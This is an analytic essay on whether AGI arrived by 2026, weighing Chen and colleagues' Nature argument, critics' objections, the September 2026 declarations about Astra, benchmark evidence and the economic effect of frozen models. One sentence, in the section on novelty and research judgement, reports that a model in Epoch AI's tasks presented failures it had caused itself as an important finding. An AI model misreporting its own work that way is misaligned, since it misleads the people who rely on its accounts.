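A laboratory could keep an AGI hidden for a while, but some people say the public is already using one. They may mean that AGI exists, or that AI can already transform the economy, whether or not it counts as AGI, but few people and firms have the access, money or skill to use it fully. These claims need separate arguments. Someone who thinks AGI needs long-term memory could accept the claim about the economy and still deny that AGI exists. Someone else could believe that AGI exists because models are as intelligent as people, but think they are too unreliable to transform the economy.

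### The argument from human intelligence

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made an early case that AGI already existed. They compared the leading models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than modern computers, but they argued that it already had the property that mattered, generality. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) replied that breathless predictions about AGI were not new and still weren't true.

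One weakness of the comparison with ENIAC is that computer scientists can define a general-purpose computer exactly, but nobody has an equally good definition of general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, suspects that much of the discussion mixes up human intelligence with universal computation.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, compare AI with people instead. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science, argued in *Nature* that current language models are AGI. Their argument has five steps:

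1. People have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current models behave in ways that would convince us if a person did the same.
5. So the best explanation of their behaviour is that they have general intelligence too.

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, setting aside LeCun's view that they don't. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they work from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Children, average adults and Einstein all have it to different degrees. A machine therefore doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or outdo everyone to qualify.

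For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think models have reached the lower two tiers and that few people reach the third.

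One objection to the third step is that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. If a teenager wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that she also remembers what happened last week and could organise a birthday party. Human abilities usually come together, so a few of them are good evidence of the rest. A model can win the medal without being able to do either of the others, so testers have to check many more abilities in a model before drawing the same conclusion.

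### Look-up tables and black boxes

Some critics would reject the argument no matter how many abilities a model had. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible input. He argues that the table could do any task that people do through a keyboard, but only its programmers would be intelligent, so intelligence can't simply be a matter of behaviour.

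Maudlin adds that we should consider everything we know about where the behaviour came from. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but a glance is no longer enough if she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. He thinks knowing how engineers built a language model should make us similarly cautious.

The look-up table is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a weaker one to inferring it from behaviour. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. No real model can store a reply to each, so it must produce its replies some other way. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models show an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being that big. But this assumes that language models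 are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin told a reader that output alone, however good, could not persuade him. The machine would have to produce its answers in a way appropriately similar to how we produce ours. He accepts that nobody understands how we do that, so although his standard may be right, nobody can yet apply it with much confidence.

Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that language models, unlike human minds, are not black boxes. We attribute intelligence to people partly because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we can explain what language models do because engineers designed them to predict the next piece of text. On this view, a claim that a system is AGI would require evidence that this mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

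No computer could pass that test, because its program and inputs fully account for whatever it does. Vannacci therefore rules out AGI on any computer, although he says it is possible in principle. But a complete account of someone's neurons would not show that she was unintelligent. "Predicting the next piece of text" also describes what a model is trained to do, not how it solves a hard problem. Bergen, one of the four researchers, says nobody has a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

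Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more practical objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, and that the difference will show up in new situations. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. In another study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people became less confident.

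This objection can be tested against later evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggled with long tasks and novelty, and that the models' solutions to open mathematical problems mainly recombined existing techniques. The point about novelty is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at unfamiliar games and another company's model has proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Epoch AI found poor research judgement in its work tasks, which supports the point about thin evidence. One model presented failures it had caused itself as an important finding.

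### Agency, bodies, errors and learning

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set their own goals, but deny that intelligence requires doing so. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers every question correctly but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, says this asserts what they need to prove. On a plausible view, a generally intelligent system has to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals when its situation changes, and pursue them flexibly.

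Starting a project is different from finding one's way through it. A lawyer who never looks for clients, but handles whatever her firm sends her, still sets many smaller goals as she works. Models increasingly do this too. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Astra has to work out the goal for itself. Conner's objection therefore counts less against AI agents than against an oracle. Choosing which projects are worthwhile is a separate ability, and a definition that requires a "highly autonomous" system may well include it.

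Chen and colleagues argue that AGI does not require a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Daniel Story replies that they first described AGI as able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is one of these tasks, the alien may be intelligent without meeting that description. Chen and colleagues can avoid this problem by excluding physical tasks, as the Levels of AGI framework does, but they then have to state the exclusion in their definition. Conner thinks the real reason for requiring a body is that an intelligent system needs feedback from its surroundings. An AI agent that runs code and reads the error messages also gets feedback, though of a limited kind.

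Critics also object that models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases. The philosopher Elisa Freschi answers that models make a completely different type of mistake. Another commenter notes that a philosophy professor can tell roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong. A model's inability to do this is a serious problem for anyone who relies on it, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that the model is intelligent, since we don't say that overconfident people lack general intelligence.

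Models also need far more examples to learn than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who took a year. Like the similar reply to Chollet, this argument works for a fixed skill such as chess, but not for learning a new game.

David Duffy instead compares models to people with neurological deficits such as amnesia, who can still be generally intelligent. This is a good defence of Chen and colleagues, but it also limits what their conclusion means, because a person with severe amnesia may be generally intelligent and still be unable to hold most jobs. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term often used for something much grander. He regards human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so AI may have it in one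 sense and not in another.

### The declarations of September 2026

Brockman, one of the executives who announced AGI in September, based his claim mainly on Astra's ability to use a computer. None of the executives relied on the argument in *Nature*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman explained that developers used to write a connector for each program they wanted AI to use, and that many programs had no way to connect. A model that can work with a screen, mouse and keyboard can use almost any software a person can. In a demonstration that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

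This makes Astra more general in an important way, but the ability to open every program doesn't make it good at every job. Brockman was also less definite than the headlines. He told Stratechery that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

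Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI", using a definition based on a billion-dollar company (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang had changed his definition. He gave no definition in September.

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, since Nvidia sells AI chips. That doesn't make his claim false, but it is a good reason to want a definition that others can check.

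AGI Society tried to supply the missing evidence. It compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, while noting that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Several of the tests would be hard to pass without a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For others, including the Turing test, AGI Society could cite results only from earlier GPT models. It found strong evidence for Astra in mathematics and unfamiliar games, but Astra scored much lower on some practical benchmarks, including 41.4% on AutomationBench. Many of the proposed dimensions had not been tested directly.

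Marcus's own standard comes from a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality:

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies; learn almost any new video game |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
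| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's tasks. This is little evidence of what AI can do unless somebody has tried them. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games suggests that it might pass the video-game task, and OpenAI used it to formalise the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which is the kind of work the last task requires. The bet's judges have broad discretion and can take months to decide.

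The bet is also a demanding test that almost no human could pass. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would have only six, so it would need at least two from the bottom row. Passing would be strong evidence for AGI, but a system could fail and still match a typical skilled adult.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage set their tasks 20 months before Astra. Forrester also wrote its criteria in advance, in August 2025, and judges that Astra has just met them. At its lowest stage, AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision". Under most of the definitions considered so far, that would not count as general.

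### Todd's gaps, checked against later models

Todd made a case against AGI in early 2026 that is easier to test. He argued that AI did not meet any of four leading definitions: the Competent level in the Levels of AGI, the ten-domain cognitive profile, OpenAI's charter, and Geoffrey Hinton's standard of being at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. His evidence was a list of things at which models were still worse than almost all humans, or worse than experts. Some of these gaps have since narrowed:

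| Gap in early 2026 | Later evidence | Has it closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom | One system found a major proof on the third day of a run, but this involved no contractors | Partly |
| Simple web navigation | Astra is good at operating a computer, though well short of perfect | Mostly |
| Piloting a drone | No direct evidence from the tests above | Unknown |
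| Running a vending machine when someone is trying to cheat it | No direct evidence from the tests above | Unknown |
| Learning from experience for longer than about a week | Astra learns new games, but Forrester notes that the learning ends with the run | No |
| Knowing how confident to be | Models up to GPT-5.5 were no better at spotting their own wrong answers on general tasks | Not by then |
| Playing Pokémon as well as children | Astra nearly always wins Slay the Spire at the base difficulty, but this is a shorter game | Probably narrower |
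| Doing novel research | AI has proved long-open conjectures, but showed poor judgement in Epoch AI's research tasks | In mathematics, yes |
| Leading a company | No direct evidence from the tests above | Unknown |

Parts of Todd's list are therefore out of date, but his conclusion doesn't depend on every gap he lists. Hinton's definition and the cognitive profile both require nearly every ability, so a system that can't retain what it learns fails both. The definition in Levels of AGI might be easier to meet, depending on what "most" means.

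Todd also answers people who say that models already have the raw intelligence and developers only need to build the right software around them. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models themselves. Even if he is wrong about that, he says, AGI doesn't exist until someone builds the software. This second argument is convincing only if the definition of AGI applies to whole systems rather than to models.

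Some of this software may matter less over time. Brockman told Stratechery that instructions OpenAI wrote to help earlier models now make Astra perform worse, although its ARC-AGI-3 scores still depended heavily on the harness.

### Which definitions the claim passes

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes a typical version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against each kind of definition. Its evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the last column adds more recent evidence.

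| What the definition measures | Verdict on the older evidence | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Can pass, if the tasks are broad enough | Stronger on most tasks |
| Economically valuable work | Undecided, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour | AI can do many more projects, but isn't doing most work |
| Position in the Levels of AGI | Fails, as only "Emerging" | No newer rating from DeepMind |
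| A full cognitive profile | Fails, mainly because of memory | No complete profile of a late-2026 model |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Fails, because the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, but not in the standard one |

The audit also considers people who reject any single definition of AGI, and who would therefore refuse to give a verdict.

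The verdict on learning has changed the most. Someone who treats the ARC games as a sufficient test, which ARC Prize does not, could now reasonably say that the claim passes. The verdict on the cognitive profile may have changed too, but someone would have to run the tests to find out.

According to the audit, the wording of the claim subtly combines two different standards. "A well-educated adult" comes from the cognitive-profile definition, which requires a system to match that adult in every domain. "Outperforms on many tasks" is a much easier standard to meet. The combination makes the claim sound as demanding as a cognitive profile while requiring far less. A supporter can reply that the demanding definitions test for the wrong things, such as solving contrived puzzles. According to the audit, this is a legitimate argument for choosing an easier definition, but people should make that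 argument openly.

Chen and colleagues do make it openly, since they spend much of their essay arguing about what general intelligence does not require. But the audit also criticises people for often choosing the tasks after seeing what the systems can do, and this applies to Chen and colleagues. They published their three tiers when, by their own account, models had already reached two of them. They make a similar complaint about sceptics, whom they accuse of revising their predictions of failure after each new success. Both sides could avoid this suspicion by committing to a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did.

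The author did all the scoring himself, and the framework still needs independent evaluators. The main result, that the definitions disagree, doesn't depend on the fine details, because they measure such different things that agreement would be surprising.

### Transformative capability, unevenly distributed

A supporter of the claim about the economy can avoid this dispute, because it doesn't mention general intelligence. The argument is:

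1. What AI can do in tests carries over to real work.
2. The remaining barriers are to adoption, not in the AI itself.
3. Full adoption would transform the economy.

Each premise is partly true. Fable 5.2's freelance projects are good evidence that ability in tests can carry over to real work, but no model met Epoch AI's staff standard, which shows that it often doesn't. Some startups found more uses for AI after seeing case studies, so part of what held them back was a barrier to adoption. When an AI can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the barrier is a limit in the AI itself.

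Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the third premise. They cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, by at most 0.66% over ten years. But Acemoglu based this estimate, and the rest of his argument, on the AI of 2024.

### If models stopped improving

If nobody improved today's AI models or trained new ones, people could still spend the next twenty years writing better software around them, making cheaper chips, retraining staff, reorganising firms and changing laws. Whatever AI contributed to the economy of 2046 would come from abilities that models already have. If AI still transformed the economy, that would mean transformative capability exists today.

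If AI can do a share $s$ of all work and saves a fraction $c$ of the labour and other costs of that work, the same resources can produce $1/(1-sc)$ times as much. This assumes that people put everything they save to equally productive use elsewhere.

| Share of work AI can do | Saving on that work | Extra output after 20 years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 0.5 points |
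| 40% | 75% | 43% | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 90% | 426% | 8.7 points |

The top row may be closest to what models can do now. If half of all wages pay for work at a computer, and Fable 5.2 could do the same share of that work as it does of freelance projects, AI could do about a fifth of all work. The 50% saving allows for the cost of having people check the results. The gain would be worth more than $3 trillion a year in the United States. Spread over twenty years, it would add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would make AI a very important technology but would be too little for an industrial revolution.

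Better software could move the economy towards the middle row. Engineers have tripled a model's score on the ARC games without retraining it, so twenty years of similar engineering might double the share of work that today's models can do. An extra 1.8 percentage points of growth would roughly equal a rich country's normal growth from all sources. Todd points out that electricity, computers and the internet each helped sustain growth of about 2% a year but did not raise it. On his view, the middle row might describe another technology of that kind, though someone else could call it transformative.

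The bottom row seems out of reach for frozen models, since it would require AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, with very little checking. The freeze would also make some weaknesses worse. By 2046 an AI contract drafter would have to look up any law made after 2026 each time it needed it, whereas a lawyer would have spent twenty years learning it. Reorganising a firm can't enable a model to learn on the job, though good notes and search tools might partly compensate.

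The calculation may be too pessimistic because it covers only cheaper versions of existing work. If today's models can also discover new drugs or materials, the gains could be much larger. The recent proofs in mathematics make this more plausible, although a new drug, unlike a proof, still has to pass clinical trials.

The thought experiment also excludes the models' ability to help build better models, which may be their most important ability. If AI could take over most AI research, today's models might transform the economy through their successors, even if they could never do so themselves. Whether this counts as having transformative capability depends partly on whether the definition covers what a model could lead to or only what it can do itself.

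Narayanan forecasts a couple of decades of gains from existing models, which fits the top or middle row. His forecast doesn't support the view that today's models will produce explosive growth once enough people learn to use them.

### Is the dispute only about words?

Brockman and Walsh might have very little to disagree about if they couldn't use the term "AGI", since they could agree about everything Astra can and can't do. That would suggest their dispute is mostly about what the term means.

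Chen and colleagues disagree with their critics about more than the meaning of "AGI". Without the word, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still expect models to fail in unfamiliar situations where an equally high-scoring person would succeed, and Maudlin would still deny that output alone could ever show intelligence. People also disagree about how rich the world would be in 2046 if models stopped improving, and that disagreement doesn't depend on how they define AGI either.

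Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a vague place that is easy to name from afar. Suppose some friends are driving to the mountains. From 300 kilometres away, "the mountains" is a good enough name for their destination. Once the road starts to climb, one says they have arrived and another says these are only foothills. They can agree on the height of every hill and still disagree about whether they have arrived, because nobody defined where the mountains begin. Similarly, "AGI" was a useful name for a goal when AI was far from it, and has become less useful as AI has got closer.

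On this view, looking for the exact day AGI arrived is a mistake, and Brockman's range of three models is more sensible than Huang's announcement. Some answers are still better than others, even though the term is vague. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that could do everything any person can do clearly would be.

The comparison is incomplete because height is a single quantity. The travellers will therefore agree eventually if they keep climbing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the assumption that we can rank all intelligences along a single line with humans as the benchmark. If a model is far better than people at mathematics but has a far worse memory, there may be no answer to whether it is more or less intelligent than people overall. Further gains in mathematics would not settle the question, though a good memory might.

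Todd recommends replacing the term "AGI" with specific milestones from the AI Futures Project, such as an AI that can replace a project's entire software engineering staff, or one that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These terms have vague edges too, but people could at least check a company's claim that it had replaced all its programmers. Todd also argues against declaring AGI early, because people who hear that it is here and notice that little has changed may conclude that it was never a big deal, and be unprepared for a system that can do almost everything they can.
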